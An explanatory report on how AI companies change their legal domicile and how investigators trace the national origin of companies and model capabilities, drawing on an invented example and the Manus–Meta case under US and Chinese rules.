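# Corporate redomiciling and tracing where AI capabilities originate

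## Companies, countries and the origins of an AI system

Corporate redomiciling means changing the country in which a company is legally based, either by transferring its registration abroad or by placing a new foreign parent company above it. Firms in many industries do this, often for tax reasons or to reach investors. AI companies have a further motive because the United States, China and other governments now restrict who may buy advanced chips, who may invest in an AI developer and which models a public agency may use. Many of these restrictions depend on some form of nationality, but a company can change its legal base while its engineers, software and servers stay where they were. Officials who enforce the restrictions, and suppliers, investors and auditors who might accidentally break them, therefore need to look beyond a company's registration. Part of that work is establishing provenance,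 meaning the documented or tested history of a model, dataset or chip.

### One group, four countries

Palan's *Voice, Exit… Arbitrage* describes multinationals as clusters of separate legal entities in several jurisdictions. Desai's *The Decentering of the Global Firm* (2008) argued that a firm's legal home, its financial home and the home of its managers no longer need to be in the same country. *Reconceptualizing Hierarchies*, by Nell et al., names General Electric, HSBC, IBM, Lenovo, Nokia and Royal Dutch Shell among the firms that have spread out their head-office functions. The arrangement is older than the AI industry and is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

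In an invented example of redomiciling, two engineers found Tern Technology in Hangzhou, China. Three years later they create a company in the Cayman Islands and another in Singapore, and place both above the original company in the ownership structure.

| Company | Registered in | Owned by | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern Holdings | Cayman Islands | Several American funds (55 percent together), the two founders (35), staff (10) | Holds shares; has no employees |
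| Tern Pte | Singapore | Tern Holdings | Employs the chief executive and signs contracts with customers |
| Tern Technology | China | Tern Pte | Employs sixty engineers, who write the code and train the models |

Tern Holdings is registered in the Cayman Islands. Its managers work in Singapore, Americans own most of its shares, and nearly all of its staff are in China. Nothing changed in the Hangzhou office on the day the founders signed the papers. Tern is the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, because no single fund holds enough shares to control it. The beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control the group, in this case the founders and whoever is behind the funds. Tern could honestly be called either a Singaporean or a Chinese company.

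### What goes into an AI capability

A capability is something that an AI system can do, such as drafting a contract or finding a fault in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the inputs to AI capabilities as data, specialised labour and compute, which is the computing power used to train or run a model. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes AI production as a chain. A deployed model requires a trained model and the compute to run it. Training requires compute, data and algorithms. Compute requires chips, and making chips requires design software, lithography and fabrication tools. A single product may therefore have origins in a dozen countries, and anyone tracing them has to decide how far back along the chain to go.

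Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other material for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. The second stage, post-training, takes less compute and a great deal of human labour. It includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on narrower material to improve it at a particular job. Different companies sometimes carry out the two stages, which makes it harder to determine where a model's capabilities originated.

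One company's work can end up in another's model when the first company publishes its model's weights and the second builds on them. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, and a model made by further training or altering those weights is a derived model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the term "open-weight" does not imply that the training data or code is public, so people can download the weights without learning how the model was trained. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that a developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

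In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this works even when the teacher's weights are secret, and some researchers have used it to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Much of a distilled model's skill can come from a company that has no contract or other documented connection with the model's developer.

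The weights are also only part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Some of a system's ability can originate in the software around the model. When Harvey, an American company that sells AI software to law firms, ran the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 inside its own software on a test of corporate legal work, the score rose from the published 58.8 percent to 67.5, with no change to the weights. The same software raised one American model's score by 7.7 points and lowered another's by 4.2, so the gain depends on the combination of model and software.

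### Why governments ask where it came from

Governments may want to keep a rival from using their chips, or to keep a valuable technology at home. They may also fear that a foreign owner could quietly alter a model their own offices rely on. The resulting rules apply to different things, and Tern's move affects each rule differently.

Export controls require a licence before certain goods and technologies can leave a country or change hands abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips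 in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

Suppose Tern rents its compute in Malaysia. Before the move, its top company was in Hangzhou, and the licence requirement would clearly have covered a data centre that gave it significant compute. Now its top company is in the Cayman Islands and its managers are in Singapore. On paper the requirement no longer applies, though much depends on what counts as a headquarters. The same rule also requires licences based on destination, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Officials fear diversion, the delivery of controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted. Qualifying users with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are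 exempt, subject to reporting. Tern's move doesn't qualify it for this exemption, and the Malaysian data centre it uses now has trouble getting chips.

Investment rules attach mainly to the company that receives the money, so redomiciling might well help with them. Tern's American funds would worry about what lawyers call "reverse CFIUS", the screening of American investment in Chinese technology firms. CFIUS itself is the committee that screens foreign investment into the United States. Zhang, a researcher on Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, gives fear of such scrutiny as a reason why Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it (Zhang 2026).

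Technology-export laws, by contrast, follow the technology. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, and updates in 2024 and 2025 covered several kinds of AI, including voice recognition and personalised recommendation. In the Manus case, Zhang writes, the Chinese commerce ministry wanted to know whether the company had developed its core technology in China and, if so, whether the transfer abroad had complied with the law. Moving could therefore create a legal problem for Tern, because if the Hangzhou engineers hand their code to the Singapore company, that may itself count as an export.

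The effect of a procurement rule depends heavily on what it names, as a recent American example shows. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed to bar its contractors from using any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". The law firm Jenner & Block told clients in *AI for GSA Contractors* that this would cover foreign open-source model components inside an American contractor's product. Industry objected. By June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA had replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models developed, managed and operated by American-incorporated entities free of foreign control. The new version allowed incidental foreign components if they posed no security or control risk.

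Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause at the start of October, as a deviation from its existing regulations ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had sought, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Between March and June, its emphasis had moved from the origin of every part towards the identity of the firm responsible for the model. Tern gains nothing from either version because it was foreign both before and after its move.

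### Whose company, and whose capability?

Much confusion about AI and nationality comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whose company it is, which covers where it is legally based, who runs it and who owns it. The second is where the capability came from, which covers who wrote the code, who trained the weights, on what data and with whose compute. The answers often match, so it is easy to forget that they can differ.

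Harvey is the clearest case of a local company building on a foreign model. Its customers were using its AI agents far more than before, and renting other companies' models had become very expensive. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50 percent at the start of 2026 to minus 50 percent by June. In August it released Tenet, its own model for legal work. Although OpenAI is one of its investors, Harvey made Tenet by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, perhaps a hundredth of the low-end requirement for a leading pre-training run. Harvey also used another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to grade the practice work during training.

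Harvey's own results suggest that Tenet's skill at completing long legal assignments owes a lot to Harvey, while its general reasoning comes mostly from Moonshot. On a benchmark of such assignments that Harvey designed, Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as plain Kimi K3. On the hard questions of PRBench, an outside test of professional reasoning, the two were nearly level, at 36.8 and 36.0 percent. A purchasing officer who asks only about the company will correctly be told that it is American. But according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, a European law firm would rely on a chain of documentation that begins in Beijing.

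Under the European Commission's guidelines, The Next Web explains, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version, and so responsible for it, only if the change is significant. The marker for a significant change is about a third of the original training compute. Tenet almost certainly falls far short. Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, also started from a Moonshot model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that Moonshot's base accounted for roughly 25 percent of all the compute spent on training Composer 2. If so, Cursor added roughly three times the original amount, nine times the European marker. The figure is Cursor's own, and the company gave it only after outsiders had noticed the connection. Compute is also a crude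 measure of origin, since the last three quarters of the training may not have supplied three quarters of the ability.

The Saudi company Humain has released one model developed in Saudi Arabia and one that originated abroad. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on the spread of Chinese base models, recounts that in August 2025 Humain released ALLaM 34B, which more than 120 specialists had trained from scratch inside Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 it launched Humain M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that its size, 428 billion parameters (weights) with 23 billion active at a time, exactly matched that of MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the man who had announced Humain's model then confirmed the connection. According to the formal announcement, which GDN Online carried, Humain had commissioned the model and MiniMax had delivered it, with further training on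 more than a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of Arabic material.

A company's origin and its capability's origin can also differ in the opposite way. If Tern's founders had resigned from a Chinese firm, moved to Singapore with no files, hired engineers there, and written and trained everything after they arrived, some people might still call the company Chinese because of its founders' passports. But the capability would be Singaporean under the test Zhang thinks regulators are moving towards, which looks at where engineers write the code, train the algorithms and gather the data. Her essay is one scholar's reading of a few official signals, and no statute states the test so clearly. Zhang also counts talent among an AI firm's real assets, and an emigrant team takes its knowledge with it. Her essay leaves open whether that knowledge is an export from the old country or simply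 the property of the people who have it, and governments and emigrants will probably disagree.

### The order of an inquiry

An investigator examining Tern does best to start with the move, because it leaves dated documents that show what the group looked like before and after. The next step is to identify the nationality test in the particular rule at issue, since that decides which facts to collect. Looking up a place of registration takes minutes, but establishing the real headquarters may take months. The investigator then turns to the owners, some of which may be front companies set up to hide the real buyer, owner or user.

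Tracing the capability is a separate task from tracing the company. Compute is a sensible place to start, because chips are physical objects that somebody bought, housed and powered. The model comes next. If Tern says it trained its weights from scratch, a tester can compare the weights, or the model's answers, with those of likely ancestors. The training data is usually harder to get, and it may include outputs copied from another company's model. The investigator then considers whether a foreign official with no reason to trust Tern or its government could rely on the logs, invoices and signed statements. Only then can the investigator write a finding, which for a group like Tern may have to name one country for the company and another for the model.

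## How a company changes jurisdiction, and what happened to Manus

A move like Tern's usually happens in steps, over months or years, and each step changes a different legal fact. An investigator who knows the steps can work out which a company has taken and which it has only announced.

### The steps of a move

The founders first register the new companies, in Tern's case a Cayman holding company and its Singapore subsidiary. Registration alone gives these companies none of the existing business, and the Hangzhou company keeps its owners, staff and licences.

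A share exchange then turns the new company into the parent. Suppose the founders own seven ninths of the Hangzhou company and the staff own two ninths. They hand over these shares and receive the same fractions of Tern Holdings. American funds can then buy new shares in Tern Holdings. Once the funds hold 55 percent, the founders hold 35 percent and the staff 10 percent. The group now has a foreign ultimate parent, but the Hangzhou company is still a Chinese company with the same employees, contracts and debts. The exchange may need Chinese approval. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, written from a Chinese disputes lawyer's standpoint, mentions a rule on "round-trip" acquisitions, in which founders bring their own domestic company under an offshore one that they control.

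The group also moves its intellectual property. The Hangzhou company may sell its code, patents and model weights to Tern Pte in Singapore, which then owns them, or keep them and license Tern Pte to use them on agreed terms. Either way, the engineers developed the technology in Hangzhou. Transferring the intellectual property is the step most likely to need a Chinese export licence.

Moving people to Singapore gives the company there its own managers and engineers. This may change the outcome under a rule that depends on where a company has its headquarters. Employees keep their citizenship, so founders with Chinese passports remain within reach of Chinese officials whenever they travel home. A government may also treat posting an engineer abroad as a technology transfer.

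Two further steps cut the remaining ties. Buying out the earlier Chinese investors removes shareholders who might worry an American buyer or count towards an ownership limit, though it doesn't change who paid for the early research. Leaving the old market means closing the local service, dismissing the staff who stayed behind and perhaps dissolving the original company. The company may still be held responsible for what it did before it left.

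Some companies move their registration to another country through legal continuation instead of creating a new parent. The company leaves one country's register and joins another's but remains the same legal person, so it keeps its contracts, property and lawsuits without having to transfer them. The laws of both countries must allow the move. Continuation changes the law that governs the company's internal affairs, such as directors' duties and shareholders' rights. An investigator will find one company with two registration histories, whereas a new parent leaves several companies that may all still exist.

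Many of the reasons for moving are lawful and ordinary. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) lists foreign capital, quick visas and a fiercely competitive home market where profits are hard to find. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) adds low taxes and Singapore's good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and notes that nobody knows exactly how many Chinese-founded firms have moved there. Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a China-founded company presents itself as Singaporean after a move they regard as mainly formal.

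### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its founder, Xiao Hong, previously ran a Wuhan company that made tools for the WeChat platform. In April 2022 Xiao set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that summarises videos and documents. The company's engineers also developed the early version of Manus, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chambers cites.

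Accounts differ on the date of the offshore structure. Zhang places the switch to a Cayman holding company and a Singapore operating company in mid-2025. The Wire China (2026) found in corporate records that Xiao's team had set up Butterfly Effect Pte in Singapore as early as 2023, under a Cayman company called Butterfly Effect Holding. Both can be right, since the offshore companies could have existed for two years before the business moved into them. When Manus launched in March 2025, its privacy policy already named the Singapore company as the provider.

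The records also show that in January 2026 Xiao was still the Beijing company's legal representative and second-largest shareholder, which an ownership chart drawn upwards from Singapore would omit. The Beijing company therefore seems to have stood alongside the offshore group, linked to it through Xiao. Tern's Chinese company, by contrast, is at the bottom of the ownership chain, so anyone who obtains the group's chart will see it.

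In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and one of its partners joined the board. The press put the company's value at about $500 million. Semafor reports that the US Treasury then raised questions about the investment and that the company moved almost immediately afterwards. According to Zhang, Manus had 120 employees when it relocated its headquarters in June 2025, and it transferred 40 core engineers to Singapore and laid off the rest. Chambers cites media reports that most of the staff in China moved, which doesn't fit Zhang's numbers. By December the company reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, so if Zhang's count is right, it must have hired heavily after the move.

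Xiao explained the move in commercial terms, saying on a podcast that overseas users might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users, and in dollars. Venture funding in China was also shrinking. Restrictions mattered too. Manus ran mainly on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped design the American controls, told The Wire China that Manus would have lost its core product if it had remained Chinese. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that Singaporean status could also have helped it get Nvidia's advanced chips. The commercial motive is hard to separate from the wish to escape controls, because the controls were a large part of why Manus was worth less as a Chinese company.

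Manus's dependence on Claude, an American language model, also limits how much of Manus's ability anyone could call Chinese. The Chinese-built part was the software around the model, which plans the task, picks the tools and selects what information the model sees at each step.

### The sale and the order to undo it

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue operating from Singapore. Neither party disclosed a price, but press estimates run from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China, which would have completed the buy-out and the withdrawal. The Wire China could not establish which company Meta had bought, or whether the sale included the Beijing company.

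On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess, with other departments, whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology import and export, outbound investment, cross-border data and cross-border acquisitions. Tech Brew reports that by March, officials had summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country.

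On 27 April the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Meta said the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

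The authorities' public account consists of the ministry's list in January and one sentence in April. The list set out topics to assess, and the ministry has announced no finding on any of them. The April sentence gave no reasons and named no company. Chambers suggests, from its phrase "foreign acquisition of the Manus project", that officials may have looked beyond the shares of one Singapore company to the product, the team and the whole course of the restructuring. But the English text in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) has "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the purchase, so the wording is weak evidence of what officials considered.

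Any account of why Beijing acted is inference. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe, suggests that officials worried about losing user data, skilled staff and agent technology developed largely in China, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade review. Zhou also thinks they regarded Manus as a strategic asset. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic and suspects that Beijing acted because the attempt at Singapore-washing was so obvious. Both explanations are consistent with the published sentence.

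### The legal basis

Officials have publicly applied only one law, the measures on security review of foreign investment, in force since 2021. Zhou explains that a foreign investor must file before making certain military-related investments, or before gaining control of a business in a listed field such as key technologies or important information technology. Material influence over a company's personnel, finances or technology counts as control, even with less than half the shares. The preliminary review takes 15 working days, the general review 30 and the special review 60, which officials can extend. They can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and can order the parties to undo a deal they have already completed.

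Meta and Butterfly Effect Pte were both foreign companies, so it is not obvious why Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect counted as an investment in China. Chambers points to the Foreign Investment Law, which covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Research on Manus began in Beijing and much of the team came from there, so officials could treat the purchase of the Singapore company as an indirect purchase of a business with Chinese substance. This explanation is plausible, but the office has not published its reasoning. Chinese law also rules out administrative reconsideration and litigation over such a decision, so a Chinese court is unlikely to confirm or reject it.

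Chambers also infers that the ban followed a failed negotiation, because the measures let parties consult officials, answer questions and revise a deal before any prohibition. The summons in March shows that the two sides were in contact, but their discussions are not public.

Technology-export licensing, by contrast, depends on China's catalogue of banned and restricted technologies. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may freely export anything not listed if they register the contract. According to Chambers, the AI entry that commentators cited in the Manus case covered speech recognition, speech synthesis and interactive interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. It is not publicly known whether any part of Manus fell within that entry.

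Cui Fan, a professor who advises the commerce ministry, wrote on 3 January that regulators mainly needed to examine which technologies the Manus companies inside China had passed abroad, and when and how. That would mean reconstructing transfers between related companies, perhaps as far back as 2023, and matching each to a catalogue entry. For the security review, officials needed only to conclude that the deal affected national security, which may be why they chose that review.

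### Taking the deal apart

By April, Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, Gordon notes, and earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, had received their money. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

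On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again. It would delete some data going back to late December and urged affected users to back up their data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Manus AI To Resume 'Independent' Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2B Deal* (2026). The original founders were running it again by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

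A person close to the transaction described the buy-back to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). Tencent, HongShan and other investors raised money and bought the shares from Meta. They then arranged a new funding round, led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG Capital, which the company announced on 8 October. The round raised more than $500 million in new money and valued Manus at $4 billion, about eight times its reported valuation in spring 2025. Chinese capital now dominates the ownership, according to the same person, and the Chinese authorities have lifted the travel bans on Xiao and Ji.

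Manus did not return to its position before the sale. On the day of the funding announcement it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. At the start of December it still had an office in Singapore and about a hundred employees, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), and it was developing a product for the Chinese market it had abandoned. Its headquarters for overseas business remains in Singapore. Shares and user accounts could be separated again, but nobody can take back whatever Meta's engineers learned from their Manus colleagues between January and May.

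### China's rules on leaving since the Manus order

On 1 June 2026, five weeks after the order, China's cabinet, the State Council, published Order 837, which regulates outbound investment and took effect on 1 July. The review used against Manus covers foreign investment in China, while the new regulations cover assets and people leaving the country.

Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) explains the order article by article. The order covers Chinese individuals living in China as well as companies. Officials may review an outbound investment that affects national security, as well as a later transfer or sale of the assets. Under Article 13, an investor may not use staff postings, technical guidance or training to transfer restricted technology abroad without authorisation. Fines can reach 1 percent of the amount invested, but an order to sell the assets, or a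 ban of one to three years on investing abroad, would hurt most companies far more.

JunHe's article in Conventus Law argues that the regulations reach offshore restructuring and redomiciling. The two provisions it translates, on technology transfer and security review, don't mention redomiciling by name. The argument relies on the broad definition of outbound investment, which covers acquiring control or management rights abroad by contributing assets. That reading seems natural enough, but officials have yet to confirm it in a published case. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that founders' presence in China may be enough to bring them under the order, even if they don't live there permanently. According to Pillsbury's *China outbound investment regulations*, detailed rules have yet to be issued for the security review procedure and for individuals' existing offshore holdings.

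If Tern's founders moved today, they would count as investors under the order as soon as they put their Hangzhou shares into a Cayman company. Sending an engineer to Singapore to explain the code could count as an export if the technology were on the restricted list. Selling Tern Pte to an American company three years later might require a separate security review. If they had moved in 2025, their position would be less clear, because there are no rules yet for existing holdings.

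The list of restricted technologies may soon be much longer. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that foreign customers could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but that the controls would cover transferring the technology or installing it on servers abroad. Tern could then serve a customer in Paris from Hangzhou, but might need permission to copy its weights to the Malaysian data centre it rents.

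The same account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. Such registration creates a dated official record that a Chinese company supplied a model for use abroad, which would help anyone tracing a derived model such as Humain M3.

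Companies also face pressure over how they list their shares. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* describes a push by China's securities regulator against "red chip" structures, in which an offshore parent lists its shares while the business stays in China. The regulator prefers that the domestic company itself list in Hong Kong. For a group like Tern, this removes part of the reason for having a Cayman parent.

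### Whether relocation failed

Many commentators concluded that companies could no longer avoid China's requirements by moving to Singapore. Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur there, told Semafor that companies had assumed such a move freed them from those requirements, and that Manus had shown otherwise. Zhou argues more narrowly that relocation will not protect a business that remains in substance a Chinese strategic asset. Chambers adds that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough to remove that protection.

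Others told Semafor that Manus had handled the move badly. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, said companies build relocation into their operations over time, whereas Manus did it at the last minute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the provocative part was the sale to Meta, which Manus agreed to less than six months after leaving China. Semafor also reports that Beijing had approved the relocation itself. If that is right, officials objected to the sale rather than the move.

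The outcome fits this second account better. The order prohibited a purchase, but Manus still has its Singapore office, and nobody has publicly ordered it to return to Beijing. Semafor's article dates from early May, before Order 837, so it isn't a reliable guide for a company leaving China now. Explicit rules now cover staff postings and later sales, which a patient founder might have spread over several years.

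In April, Tech Brew asked whether China could block the purchase of a company no longer based there. In practice it could, because it had several means of pressure that did not depend on where Manus was registered. The founders were Chinese citizens and were in China when officials barred them from leaving. Semafor points out that Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertising in China. If the founders had stayed out of the country and found a buyer with no Chinese business, the order would have been much harder to enforce.

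Other moves to Singapore ran into trouble with Washington. TikTok set up its international headquarters there while it faced threats of an American ban, and the fast-fashion company Shein moved its headquarters there in 2021 and prepared for a listing in New York. Gordon concluded in April that neither strategy had worked, because TikTok still had to deal with a ban and Shein had not listed anywhere. TikTok's Singapore headquarters did not change the fact that its owner, ByteDance, was Chinese.

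Chinese authorities recently blocked a deal that involved no relocation, the $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss company ABB's robotics business by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Lianhe Zaobao explains that the purchase included operations in China, and that the two companies are considering leaving those out. ABB can keep its Chinese operations, but Manus had no comparable part to hold back, because Beijing apparently wanted to keep the core of the product and the people who had built it, and they were already abroad.

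Semafor cites a report by The Information that three Chinese AI companies, the model developers Moonshot and StepFun and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures. Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the start instead, so that there is no Chinese company to move.

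## Deciding which country a company counts as belonging to

Rules that restrict companies by nationality use different tests, so a relocated group can count as Chinese for an investor and Singaporean for a chip seller. Some tests rely on documents, such as a registration certificate or a list of shareholders, which a company can change within weeks. Others depend on where people work and who makes the decisions, which takes longer to change and is harder to prove.

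### Place of registration

The simplest test assigns a company to the country where it is registered, which an extract from the register can prove. Tern's founders changed where their group's top company was registered by signing papers. Governments therefore seldom let foreign registration alone free a company from a restriction, though local registration can be enough to make one apply. The US Treasury's regulations on American investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025, treat a company as Chinese if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. GSA's procurement clause likewise tests for both American incorporation and freedom from foreign control.

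A company that moves to Hong Kong joins a new register and comes under a different body of company law, but it gains nothing under the American rules. Morrison Foerster points out that US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China, and Treasury's investment programme covers Hong Kong and Macau along with the mainland.

Registration has mattered most for the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports of specified items need a licence. BIS traditionally applied a listing to the named company and to any part of it that was not legally distinct, such as a branch in the same country trading under another name. A separately registered subsidiary could keep buying until BIS listed it too. A listed company could restore its supplies by forming another one, so BIS had to keep publishing rules to add new subsidiaries.

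### Headquarters, and the chip rule that follows a company abroad

The main American chip restriction depends on where a company has its headquarters. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies worldwide, so an exporter needs the same licence to supply a Hangzhou company's subsidiary in Singapore or Frankfurt.

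For about a year, exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for those chips worldwide and absorbed the older requirement. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the trade community could not tell whether the older controls had lapsed too. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion by deciding that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress.

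BIS answered on 31 May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It reasoned that the headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce covered only chips going to other companies. On 17 June the agency added, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the guidance also applied to computers and other products containing such chips. The guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define "bona fide" or say when it would issue more guidance for these operators. In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, kept the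 headquarters test and extended it to rented computing power.

None of BIS's explanatory documents on this requirement defines "headquartered". The longest, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), uses the word repeatedly. One question describes a company located in China but headquartered in the United States or certain other countries, so BIS evidently treats the location of a factory or office as separate from the headquarters. The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term in its opening explanation without defining it. The rule also amends the part of the export regulations that contains their definitions, which is the first place for an exporter to look when it is unclear where a customer is headquartered.

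In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts may hear a lawsuit, the US Supreme Court held that a corporation's principal place of business is where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. The decision doesn't bind BIS, but an official asked to justify a finding would probably look at similar facts, such as where the chief executive and finance director work, where the board meets, and who approves the budget. A letterhead or a rented office would carry little weight.

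A company can get around the headquarters test by moving its managers, even if its engineers stay. Tern has sixty engineers in Hangzhou, but its headquarters isn't there if the people who instruct them live in Singapore. The move fails if a founder returns to Hangzhou for ten months a year and runs the company from there. Manus is now hard to place because its overseas headquarters is in Singapore but it has recently been hiring in Beijing. Without a definition of "headquarters", an exporter could defend treating Manus as either Singaporean or Chinese.

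### The ultimate parent

BIS has not explained in those documents what makes one company another's ultimate parent. Suppose a Shenzhen group owns 49 percent of a Singapore AI company and chooses its chief executive, while hundreds of small investors own the rest. If a parent must own more than half, the Singapore company has no parent and the exporter needs no licence on this ground. Accountants, however, normally treat a company as the parent of any company it controls, whatever percentage it owns. Under that definition, the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, and an exporter who ships without a licence has broken the rule.

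The guidance refers to an ultimate parent *company*, which seems to exclude individual owners. If two founders living in Hangzhou personally own a Singapore company, it has no parent company. Its country then depends on where it has its own headquarters, although the founders may well be running it from Hangzhou.

The obvious way to defeat this test is to place a new parent above the old one, as Tern did with its Cayman company. But the new parent's headquarters must still be located, and since Tern Holdings has no employees, the sensible choice is the place where its directors make decisions. If they meet in Singapore, Tern has a good argument that both the customer and its ultimate parent are outside China. The argument is weak if the Cayman company only signs what the Hangzhou managers send it.

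Exporters bear the legal risk of this uncertainty. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise them to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users, since a customer outside China can have a Chinese parent. Exporters can also describe the facts to BIS and ask for an advisory opinion, which takes longer but gives them a written answer. The same terms can also benefit companies. Those with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the new licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, so some groups now have a reason to look American.

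### Owning half

Ownership tests avoid many of these arguments by counting shares. The best-known is the 50 percent rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs financial sanctions. OFAC keeps a list of blocked persons, whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. The rule extends the same treatment to any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more blocked persons, even if the company itself is not listed. Stakes held by different blocked persons are added together.

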